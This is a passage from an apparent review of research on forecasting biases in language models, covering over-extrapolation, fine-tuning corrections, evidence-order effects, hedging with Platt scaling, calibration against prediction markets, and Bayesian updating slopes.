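Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the task to six models, treating GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as large and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as their smaller counterparts. For each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1, they generated 100 series with μ at 0 and a noise standard deviation of 20. They showed each model a graph of the first 40 values and asked it to forecast the next two. They then added one value to the graph and asked again, for five rounds in all, keeping the model's earlier answers in the conversation.

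When forecasting one step ahead, the smaller models over-extrapolated. Their perceived persistence was significantly above the true value, and the gap was larger at low ρ, as it was in people. The large models' perceived persistence was close to the true value throughout. Bini and colleagues plotted these estimates without giving the numbers, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

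The large models' bias appeared when they forecast five steps ahead. Their perceived persistence at that horizon was significantly too high, again mostly at low ρ. People's longer-term forecasts were also more biased than their short-term ones.

The method used to calculate perceived persistence makes this long-range bias look larger than the error in the forecasts. Five steps ahead, the slope of the line corresponds to ρ to the fifth power, so the researchers take the fifth root of the slope. When ρ is 0.2, the correct slope is about 0.0003, and the best forecast after a value of 10 is practically 0. A model that forecasts 0.5 has a slope of 0.05, and the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.55. Its perceived persistence is almost as wrong as that of the judge who said 6, although its forecast is off by only half a unit in a series with noise of 20. The large models did err in a consistent direction,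 but the practical effect on accuracy at low ρ may have been small.

In another version, Bini and colleagues told the large models that the series followed the autoregressive equation, with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. The models' one-step forecasts became more biased, but the same information made no difference to people's forecasts. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information can interfere with rational answers. The range may also have contributed, because ruling out negative values of ρ justifies a somewhat higher estimate when the true value is near 0.

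The difference between large and small models is also hard to attribute to size alone. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and Bini and colleagues list it as scoring slightly higher than GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge. The models also had to read the values from a graph, so some could have had more trouble working out the persistence because they were worse at reading charts.

### Forecasts of stock returns

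Shares that did well in one week tend to do slightly worse in the next, a pattern economists call short-term reversal. The weight on last week's return in a forecast should therefore be zero or slightly negative, and a positive weight is over-extrapolation.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected returns over the coming week. GPT-4o received 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without names or dates, and produced its own ranking. The researchers then estimated how much weight each week's return had in the rankings.

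When ranking stocks, GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, while people gave it about three times the weight. Because actual returns tended to reverse, GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the stocks' later performance.

The model could not simply have been recalling past prices. Chen and colleagues created new contests for March to November 2024, after the model's training data ended, and the weight on the latest return was 25.6, compared with 23.3 in earlier contests. The weights also barely changed when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows. A forecaster using financial knowledge would have reason to treat cash flows and share returns differently, so the result suggests a general tendency to extend sequences of numbers. GPT-4o also extrapolated from price charts, so the position of the latest return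 in a list cannot be the whole explanation.

Other models showed the same pattern as GPT-4o, which was also among the smaller models that over-extrapolated in the autoregressive task. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole stock market, the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67, and showed similar extrapolation. In simulated series, GPT-4o over-extrapolated more when persistence was low, and did so even when rises tended to be followed by falls.

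Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o accurately estimated the uncertainty of its forecasts. For 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023, they gave it up to ten years of monthly returns and asked for an expected return, a low value and a high value. Actual returns should have fallen below the low value 10% of the time and above the high value 10% of the time, leaving 80% between them.

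Only about 69% of actual returns fell between GPT-4o's low and high values. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have captured 78%. Most of the misses were at the top, where 19% of returns exceeded the high value, while 11% fell below the low value. GPT-4o's average forecast was 2.0% a month, well above the average actual return of 1.12%, yet its forecasts still underestimated how often a stock makes a very large gain. Stating intervals that are too narrow is a separate error from overweighting recent returns, because a forecaster could weight every past return correctly and still state too little uncertainty.

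Prompting reduced the over-extrapolation but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues tried asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, to use a statistical model in its analysis, and to avoid behavioural biases. The most effective method, which cut the bias by roughly 30%, was to have GPT-4o reflect on a well-known paper about investors' expectations and then write a better prompt for itself.

### Fine-tuning on better forecasts

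Gao and colleagues argued that the bias is in the model's parameters, so changing the prompt cannot correct it. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, on examples of good forecasts.

They first measured the model's bias on the autoregressive task, using lists of numbers instead of graphs. In one round the model forecasts a value two steps ahead, and in the next round, after seeing one more number, it forecasts the same value one step ahead. Their measure uses the difference between these forecasts, called the forecast revision. If the model overreacts to the new number, it revises too far, so after an upward revision the outcome tends to fall below the new forecast.

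The researchers fitted a line relating the forecast error (the outcome minus the later forecast) to the revision. A slope of −0.456 means that for every 10 points the model raises its forecast, the outcome falls short of the later forecast by an additional 4.56 points on average. A slope of 0 would mean revisions do not predict errors.

Gao and colleagues retrained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product has the same dimensions as the original. For example, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix holds 25 million numbers, while a 5,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 5,000 matrix together hold 80,000, or 0.32% of that. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the correction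 has no effect until training begins. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

The training set contained about 30,000 forecasting rounds from 128 series for each value of ρ. The target in each round was the rational forecast given ρ, not the value that followed, which would have included noise. The table shows the slopes on new series, with 1,248 forecasts for each value of ρ.

| ρ | Original model | Told to be a rational investor | Warned about extrapolation | After fine-tuning |
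|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Telling the model to be a rational investor made almost no difference. The warning helped most when persistence was high, but every slope remained significantly below zero. After fine-tuning, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

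However, these slopes do not show a remaining error in the two-step forecasts. When ρ is 0, the correct forecast is always 0, so a perfect forecaster's answers would not vary. The next table compares the standard deviation of the forecasts with the long-run value that follows from the process. It leaves out ρ = 1, for which no such value exists.

| ρ | One step: correct | One step: original | One step: fine-tuned | Two steps: correct | Two steps: original | Two steps: fine-tuned |
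|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

The one-step forecasts improved greatly and came close to the correct spread. The two-step forecasts still varied far too much at low persistence, and at ρ = 0 they averaged 6.0 instead of 0. The slope does not capture this problem, because erratic two-step forecasts make the revisions larger without worsening the one-step errors, which can push the slope toward zero.

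The prompt may also have exaggerated the original bias. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value, so an answer of "no change" implied a persistence of 1. The comparison before and after fine-tuning is still fair if the prompt stayed the same. But the new series came from the same six processes as the training series, with the same mean and noise, so the test does not show that fine-tuning would improve forecasts for other kinds of series.

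Gao and colleagues also tested monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Nobody knows the rational forecast of a stock's return, so they trained the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. They used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training and tested the model on 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

The original model gave the latest monthly return a weight of 0.394. Telling it to be a rational investor raised the weight to 0.430, and the warning about extrapolation lowered it to 0.234. After fine-tuning, the weight was −0.120, compared with −0.048 for actual returns, so the fine-tuned model expected reversals about two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. Reversals may have been stronger in the training period, or the model may have learned the pattern too strongly.

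Fine-tuning also introduced a new error. The original model's average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average actual return, but the fine-tuned model's was 2.9%. Compounded over a year, that is a gain of about 41% instead of 14%. The fine-tuned forecasts were slightly better for comparing stocks. Before fine-tuning, higher forecasts went with slightly lower returns, and afterwards they went with slightly higher ones, although the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns within firms and months. An investor might benefit a little from using the fine-tuned forecasts to compare stocks, but would greatly overestimate future returns by taking them at face value.

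### The order of evidence in a prompt

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of evidence order using criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The researchers divided the transcripts into separate pieces of evidence and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each supported or contradicted guilt. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, then acted as the court, receiving the evidence over three rounds and deciding after each whether to convict.

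In one condition, the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and in the other the order was reversed. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so the verdicts after the third round should agree.

Cheng and colleagues found that both large and small models convicted significantly more often when the strongest evidence for guilt came first. They interpret this as primacy, or giving early evidence too much weight, and it persisted when they told the models to follow Bayes' rule. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts the opposite bias, recency, in people who judge mixed evidence one piece at a time.

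Only the verdicts after the third round can establish an order effect. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to follow Bayes' rule, the model convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round if the strongest evidence came first, and in 21.9% if that evidence came last. But after one round GPT-5 had seen different evidence in the two conditions, so even a perfect Bayesian could have given different verdicts.

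Cheng and colleagues also observed that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The fall alone does not show primacy, because rates should fall if the later evidence pointed to innocence. If it weakly supported guilt, the rates should have risen slightly, and a fall would suggest that the models were averaging the evidence, which tends to produce recency. Asking for a single verdict after all the evidence would help test for primacy, because a model that has already voted to convict may be sticking to its earlier answer.

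## Hedged and slanted probabilities in model forecasts of events

When models forecast events, they may hedge by keeping their probabilities too close to 50%, or they may favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the evidence.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, prominently claims that language models hedge. In this system, several agents running the same language model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the agents' forecasts and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the result away from 50%.

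With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110. The difference was not statistically significant.

Alur and colleagues added the correction because they concluded that models hedge, for example by forecasting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspected that post-training on human feedback was the cause, but did not test this. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

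They give two examples from o3, but neither is conclusive. In one, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. But the model had worked from a historical rate of 61%, so 60% may have been a sound forecast. In the other, it lowered the chance that a swimming record would stand through the month from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknown risks. But that month included the Paris Olympics, so 97% was not obviously too low. The correction's effect on the scores is better evidence.

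### Platt scaling

The correction is a form of Platt scaling. It converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies them by a constant a, and converts the result back into a probability. The whole calculation reduces to:

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of about 4.34 to 1 and a probability of 0.81. Similarly, 0.30 becomes 0.19, while 0.50 does not change. A value of a below 1 would move forecasts toward 50%. Alur and colleagues did not use a more general version that also adds a second constant to the log-odds, which moves every forecast toward "yes" or every forecast toward "no".

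Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 reduces its squared error by 0.055 if the event happens and increases it by 0.171 if it does not. The correction therefore improves the Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

On the 498 questions, the correction improved the score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, or by about 6%. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The correction hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and confident forecasts that are already right have little room to improve. When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104, so the best correction for one set may not be the best for another.

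### Why an average can be too moderate

The improvement shows that the averages were too close to 50% on these questions. It does not show that the individual forecasts were.

In the example of the two bags of poker chips, one red chip justifies a 70% chance that the bag is the mostly red one, and two justify 84%. If two people each see a different one of those chips, both correctly say 70%. Neither person hedged, but their average, also 70%, is too moderate given what they know together. Multiplying the log-odds of that average by 2 gives the correct 84%. If both people had seen the same chip, the right multiplier would be 1, because the second forecast would add no information.

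The ten forecasts in the AIA Forecaster's test fall between these cases. They came from the same model, but each agent chose its own searches and could find different articles.

Scatter among forecasts can also pull their average too close to 50% when the justified probability is near 0% or 100%. If the evidence justifies 98%, a forecast can be at most 2 percentage points too high but up to 98 points too low, so the average of several noisy forecasts will tend to fall below 98%.

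Alur and colleagues took the constant √3 from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of several experts, so it is not an estimate of how much models hedge.

Their results for people support the same conclusion. When they applied Platt scaling to the median of about eight superforecaster answers per question, a constant of 1.72 gave the best score. Pooling alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that superforecasters habitually hedge.

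For the AIA Forecaster, the best constant was 2.27. Hedging by o3 could explain part of the higher figure, but the ten agents may also have gathered more varied information than the eight people did. Alur and colleagues chose both constants to get the best score on the same 498 questions, so part of the difference could be chance. Fitting the constant to single forecasts would be more informative, because it would remove the effect of pooling.

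### The same correction with GPT-5.1

In a follow-up study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to single forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Platt scaling with √3 slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not report whether the change was statistically significant.

The two tests differed in several ways.

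| | AIA Forecaster | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast corrected | Average of ten runs | Single run |
| Questions | 498, asked as of July 2024 | 1,587, released from May to July 2026 |
| Scoring | Every question counted equally | 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, each group counting for half |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

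The study calls the corrected forecasts ensemble means, but 0.1517 is the score of the single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

These two scores imply a standard deviation of about 10 to 11 percentage points between runs on the same question. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between them. Here it reduced the squared error by 0.0100, so the variance was about 0.011.

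Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 magnifies much of that noise, because it stretches differences near 50% by a factor of about 1.7. Suppose the evidence justifies 50%, but single runs randomly give 40% or 60%. The correction changes these forecasts to 33% and 67%, which are further from 50%. It could therefore make GPT-5.1's single forecasts worse even if the model hedges on average. Applying the correction to the ten-run averages would have helped to settle this, and Yuan and colleagues had the forecasts to do it.

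The prompt's wording doesn't easily explain the result. It stated that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which might be expected to encourage GPT-5.1 to hedge and so make the correction more useful.

Another part of the study suggests that simple corrections would have achieved little. It mainly aimed to make forecasts of related events consistent, so that, for example, a candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% never exceeds the chance of winning by at least 1%. For each question, the researchers generated a group of logically related questions and collected GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for all of them. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts, rewarding it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

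This reduced the Brier score by 9.3% and the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. A version of the smaller model that saw the questions and probabilities but not the reasoning reduced the Brier score by only 2.7%. That version could have learned to move every forecast away from 50% if that had improved accuracy. Its small gain suggests that GPT-5.1's main problem was how it handled particular evidence, although the reward for staying close to the original forecasts also limited how far the smaller model could move them.

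### Comparing models with prediction markets

Some researchers compare models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 80 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 80%.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. The study tested 23 models on 1,367 events, each with one or more yes-or-no questions. Every model received the same news sources and market prices, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison.

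Yang and colleagues plotted the models' probabilities against the market's on a sample of 100 events, for questions that resolved to "yes". Most of the models' forecasts were lower than the market's. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market's probability was almost that high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when the price was around 50% to 60%, but it tended not to give very high probabilities. Yang and colleagues call this pattern systematic conservatism, meaning caution relative to the market rather than conservatism in revising beliefs.

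Any less informed forecaster looks cautious when judged only on events that happened. Suppose a market gives ten events a 90% chance and another ten a 10% chance, and nine of the first group and one of the second happen. A forecaster that knows only that half of such events happen gives all twenty a 50% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, but among the ten events that happened, the market's average probability was 82% and the forecaster's was 50%. The forecaster's average is lower only because it had less information.

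A bias toward "no" would look the same. If a model lowers all its probabilities, its forecasts will seem hedged for events that happen and confident for events that don't. Plotting the questions that resolved to "no" would reveal this bias but would not distinguish hedging from a lack of information, because both keep forecasts too high for events that don't happen.

The prompt in this experiment included the market's prices, so the models had some access to the market's information. A model may still have combined the price with a less informed estimate of its own. If the price implies 95% and the model's own estimate is 75%, weighting them equally gives 85%. Whether this is a mistake depends on how reliable the price is, as with the credible anchors in Jhang's study.

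The market's confidence was also an imperfect standard. Yang and colleagues measured calibration by grouping forecasts by probability and averaging the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Across all events, the average gap was 0.069 for the market and between 0.041 and 0.067 for the five models they highlight, which include the four above. These figures do not show the direction of the errors, but they give little reason to think that the models would have done better by copying the market's confidence. The best-calibrated of all 23 models was o3, which supposedly needed a correction for hedging in the AIA Forecaster.

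### Evidence of overconfidence

Other tests have found overconfidence instead of hedging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and used it to test five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models received each question and its resolution rules, but no news or market prices. All five were overconfident.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the prompt was easy to misread. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes". Some models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they had chosen. GPT-5.2's published accuracy figures imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", they conflicted with its answers on more than two-thirds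 of the questions.

When GPT-5.2 stated a confidence above 90%, its answers were wrong about 28% of the time, which is far too often for such confident answers. Only 34% of the events happened, which Nel treats as a catastrophic failure of calibration, but that figure is not the share of answers that were correct.

A safer comparison sets each model's accuracy against its average confidence in the answer it rated more likely, counting a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". This gives nearly the same result whichever way a model interpreted the instruction.

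| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still more confident than their accuracy justified, although the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was small for a sample of 300 questions.

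The lack of news may explain much of the contrast with the AIA Forecaster. Alur and colleagues also ran their system with and without search on markets that were still open, 64 of which closed soon afterwards. On those 64, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Hedging alone cannot produce a score of 0.361, because forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. Without current information, the system must often have given confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The sample is small, but it shows that a system that seems to hedge under some conditions can be overconfident under others.

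The comparison with expert forecasters is less informative about the direction of models' errors. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving them summaries of news articles and combining five forecasts per question. Brier scores ranged from 0.135 for the best model, o3, to 0.274 for the worst, GPT-4o mini. Experts with strong records on the site, who answered a subset of the questions, did significantly better than the leading models.

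Lu describes models from 2023 as often overconfident, tending to give very high or very low probabilities. Brier scores alone cannot show whether the 12 newer models' errors came from too much confidence or too little. Even GPT-4o mini's score is less than two standard errors above 0.25, so it does not clearly rule out hedging.

### A preference for "yes" or "no"

A model can also favour one answer over the other. In a study published in May 2026, some models leaned toward "yes" and others toward "no", so a correction that assumes the same direction for all models would make some models' forecasts worse. Platt scaling with a single constant cannot remove this lean because it treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically.

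The average signed error can be misleading here too. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10% chance for each of many events, and a forecaster who hedges gives each 25%. The average error is +15 percentage points, which looks like a preference for "yes". If the evidence justified 90% instead, the same forecaster's average error would be negative.

Asking each question in both directions avoids this problem. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it will not, the total of 115% shows a lean toward "yes", whereas a total below 100% would show a lean toward "no". A model that hedges evenly might change 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%, which still add up to 100%.

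Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 both versions of nearly all their questions. The average squared difference between the two forecasts' total and 100% was 0.0468, equivalent to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced the figure to 0.0112, which suggests that about 85% of the squared difference came from random variation between runs. The rest amounts to a persistent gap of about 8 points in the total, or 4 points per forecast.

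That is an upper limit on GPT-5.1's average lean toward either answer. The true figure could be much lower, because squaring removes the direction of each gap, and gaps above and below 100% may largely cancel out. Platt scaling increased the squared difference by 61%, to 0.0756. For example, if the forecasts for an event and its opposite are 60% and 50%, Platt scaling raises the first to 67% and leaves the second unchanged, so the total rises from 110% to 117%.

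The wording also affected accuracy. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their opposites, although a consistent forecaster would score the same on both. A lean toward "no" would produce this gap if most of the original events did not happen. The reversed questions may also have been harder to interpret.

### Telling the explanations apart

Three forecasters might each give a 70% chance to an event that a well-informed observer would put at 90%, the first because it hedges, the second because it lacks information, and the third because it favours "no". Their records over many events would differ, as would their answers to the reversed question. The table assumes that the first and third forecasters each apply a fixed adjustment to the log-odds, and that the second is calibrated.

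| Forecaster | Share of events given 70% that happen | Share of events given 30% that happen | Answer to the reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Lacks information | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Favours "no" | 90% | 62% | 3% |

A researcher could estimate these patterns by fitting the more general version of Platt scaling to all outcomes, including events that did not happen. A multiplier above 1 would indicate hedging, and one below 1 would indicate overconfidence. A negative constant added to the log-odds would indicate a preference for "yes", and a positive one a preference for "no", because the constant corrects the lean. A calibrated forecaster who lacked information would need neither correction.

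The fit would also have to account for noise in single forecasts, which pushes the multiplier down, and for pooling of different information, which pushes it up. Supplying the same articles every time, as Prophet Arena does, and averaging many runs of one model would remove most of the noise without adding information from separate searches. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would reduce the pull toward the middle that scatter causes near 0% and 100%.

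A further check would be to change the information the model receives. If a model gives 70% because it has seen only an old opinion poll, a reliable report that settles the matter should move its forecast close to 0% or 100%. A model that hedges would still stay further from either extreme. However, researchers can disagree about how much a real news report should change a forecast. They can avoid this problem by asking for the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn that contains 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, because the prompt contains everything relevant and the correct answer is 90%.

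## How far models revise a belief when new evidence arrives

Starting with a probability too close to 50% is a different error from revising it too little or too much when news arrives, and a forecaster can make either error without the other. Studies have found that language models sometimes revise too little and sometimes too much, and that the same model can do both.

### The update slope

Bayes' rule says to compute the new log-odds of a hypothesis by adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the old log-odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

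Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a drug works, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A trial then produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The odds should rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%, an increase in log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that answers 75% (odds of 3 to 1) has raised its log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the required amount. A model that answers 96% (odds of 24 to 1) has raised them by ln 16, or 2.77, which is twice the required amount.

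Researchers compare the observed and required changes in belief across many pieces of evidence by fitting a line that predicts the observed change from the required one. A slope of 1 is correct, a slope below 1 indicates conservatism, and one above 1 indicates overreaction. Edwards's rough estimate implies slopes between 0.2 and 0.5 for people in the poker-chip experiment.

The slope of observed changes against required changes is different from the correlation between them. A model that always moves exactly half as far as it should has a slope of 0.5 but a perfect correlation. If researchers can only estimate the required changes, errors in those estimates flatten the slope, and a correct judge may look conservative.

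### Evidence of too little revision

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained-only models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The largest had 14.8 billion parameters.

The researchers treated the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text as its belief. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability of each name with and without an earlier remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. To find how much the remark should change these probabilities, they reversed the order, giving the model each name and measuring the probability of the remark. Because this standard comes from the model's own probabilities, the test measures whether they are consistent with one another, not whether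 they are accurate about Austen's readers.

Every model had a slope below 1. The slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models for which the study lists figures, and larger models generally had slopes closer to 1.

Measurement error could explain much of this shortfall. The probability of a remark's exact wording is a rough guide to how strongly the remark favours one author. If that roughness were the only reason for the imperfect correlations, dividing each slope by the square of the correlation would remove its effect. This gives about 0.87 (0.48 / 0.74²) for the largest Qwen model, 0.84 for the largest Llama model and 0.74 for the largest Falcon model. These figures are upper limits, so the three models did revise too little by this standard, but the shortfall is perhaps much smaller than in the raw slopes. For the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models the limit is above 1, so they could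 have revised too little or too much. Imran and colleagues did not settle the cause, but they noticed that slopes were lower when the evidence was less probable text.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) took the norm from the rules of a game instead. The model and an opponent repeatedly choose action A or B, and the opponent is one of two known types, which differ in how often they choose A. If one type chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%, every A, whether the first or the tenth, should multiply the odds that the opponent is the 70% type by 7/3, just as a red chip does in Edwards's task.

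The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also decoded beliefs from the models' activations using linear probes, simple statistical models trained to predict the opponent's true type. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for the decoded beliefs started near 1 and fell below it as the game went on. The updates also shrank in a poker game and a hidden-identity game, and in Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. By round 10 of the simple game, the correlation between the decoded updates and the required ones had fallen by more than half. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than the decoded ones in the early rounds, and they also got worse as the game went on.

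A model that tracks the share of A's instead of their number would produce this pattern. If six of the first nine actions were A, another A raises the share only from 67% to 70%, but an A in round 2 could raise it much more. Lopes explained conservatism in people by a similar kind of averaging, though this explanation is only a conjecture for the models.

The Bayesian norm may also have been too strict, because it assumed that the opponent's strategy never changed, while the game's basic prompt told the models that players may adapt their strategies. A model that allowed for change would lose a little of its accumulated confidence each round, which would offset part of each new update.

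### Evidence of too much revision

Newer models overreacted to data in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, by Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments in batches to find, for example, the best protein variant or the best conditions for a chemical reaction. They saw each batch's results before choosing the next.

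Nobody knows exactly how much a given result should change the probability that a particular solvent belongs to the best recipe, so the researchers could not calculate an update slope. They instead relied on the fact that the direction of a Bayesian's next change in belief must be unpredictable. If a model's belief is at 90% but can be expected to fall to 80% after the next batch, it should already be at 80%. They therefore fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. The slope is 0 for a Bayesian. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as they would if earlier evidence had pushed them too far.

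They also compared how far beliefs moved with how much the data reduced uncertainty. A belief that goes from 50% to 80% and back has moved a lot without any net reduction in uncertainty. A Bayesian's beliefs can move this way in a single case, but over many cases the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, should equal the total reduction in uncertainty.

The researchers measured each model's beliefs by having GPT-5-mini read its written reasoning and estimate the probability the model gave to each option. These estimates are noisy, and the noise looks like overreaction because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. The researchers corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated Bayesian agent, whose slope went from −0.035 to 0.002.

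After the correction, all five models still overreacted on every dataset in the analysis. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices of experiments also showed overreaction. The models overreacted whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among unrelated things such as cars and trees.

These measures cannot fully separate overreaction to data from initial overconfidence. A model that starts out too sure of a poor ingredient will also lower its belief as results arrive, even if it weighs them correctly. The first batch of results moved beliefs about three times as much as later batches, which fits initial overconfidence. But both measures also indicated overreaction at every later step, when beliefs should have depended mostly on the results.

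*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses. A smaller check, added in February 2026, tested GPT-4o on the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model's initial belief, estimated from repeated true-or-false answers, was 0.96. After it read 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts, the belief fell to 0.51. The researchers concluded that the model had discarded its prior and relied entirely on the prompt.

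If the facts cancel out, the belief should have stayed at 0.96, but its log-odds fell by 3.1. No slope can be calculated in this case because the required change is zero. Whether the facts cancel out depends on how they would split if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that 80% of facts would support the hypothesis if it were true. An even split is uninformative if 80% would contradict the hypothesis were it false. But if it were false because health had little to do with lifespan, the facts might split evenly, and 25 on each side would then justify lowering the belief from 0.96 to below 0.001. The check covered one hypothesis and one model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of a general tendency.

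### Holding to an answer and giving way to advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can both stick to its first answer too firmly and change it too readily when criticised. The study tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

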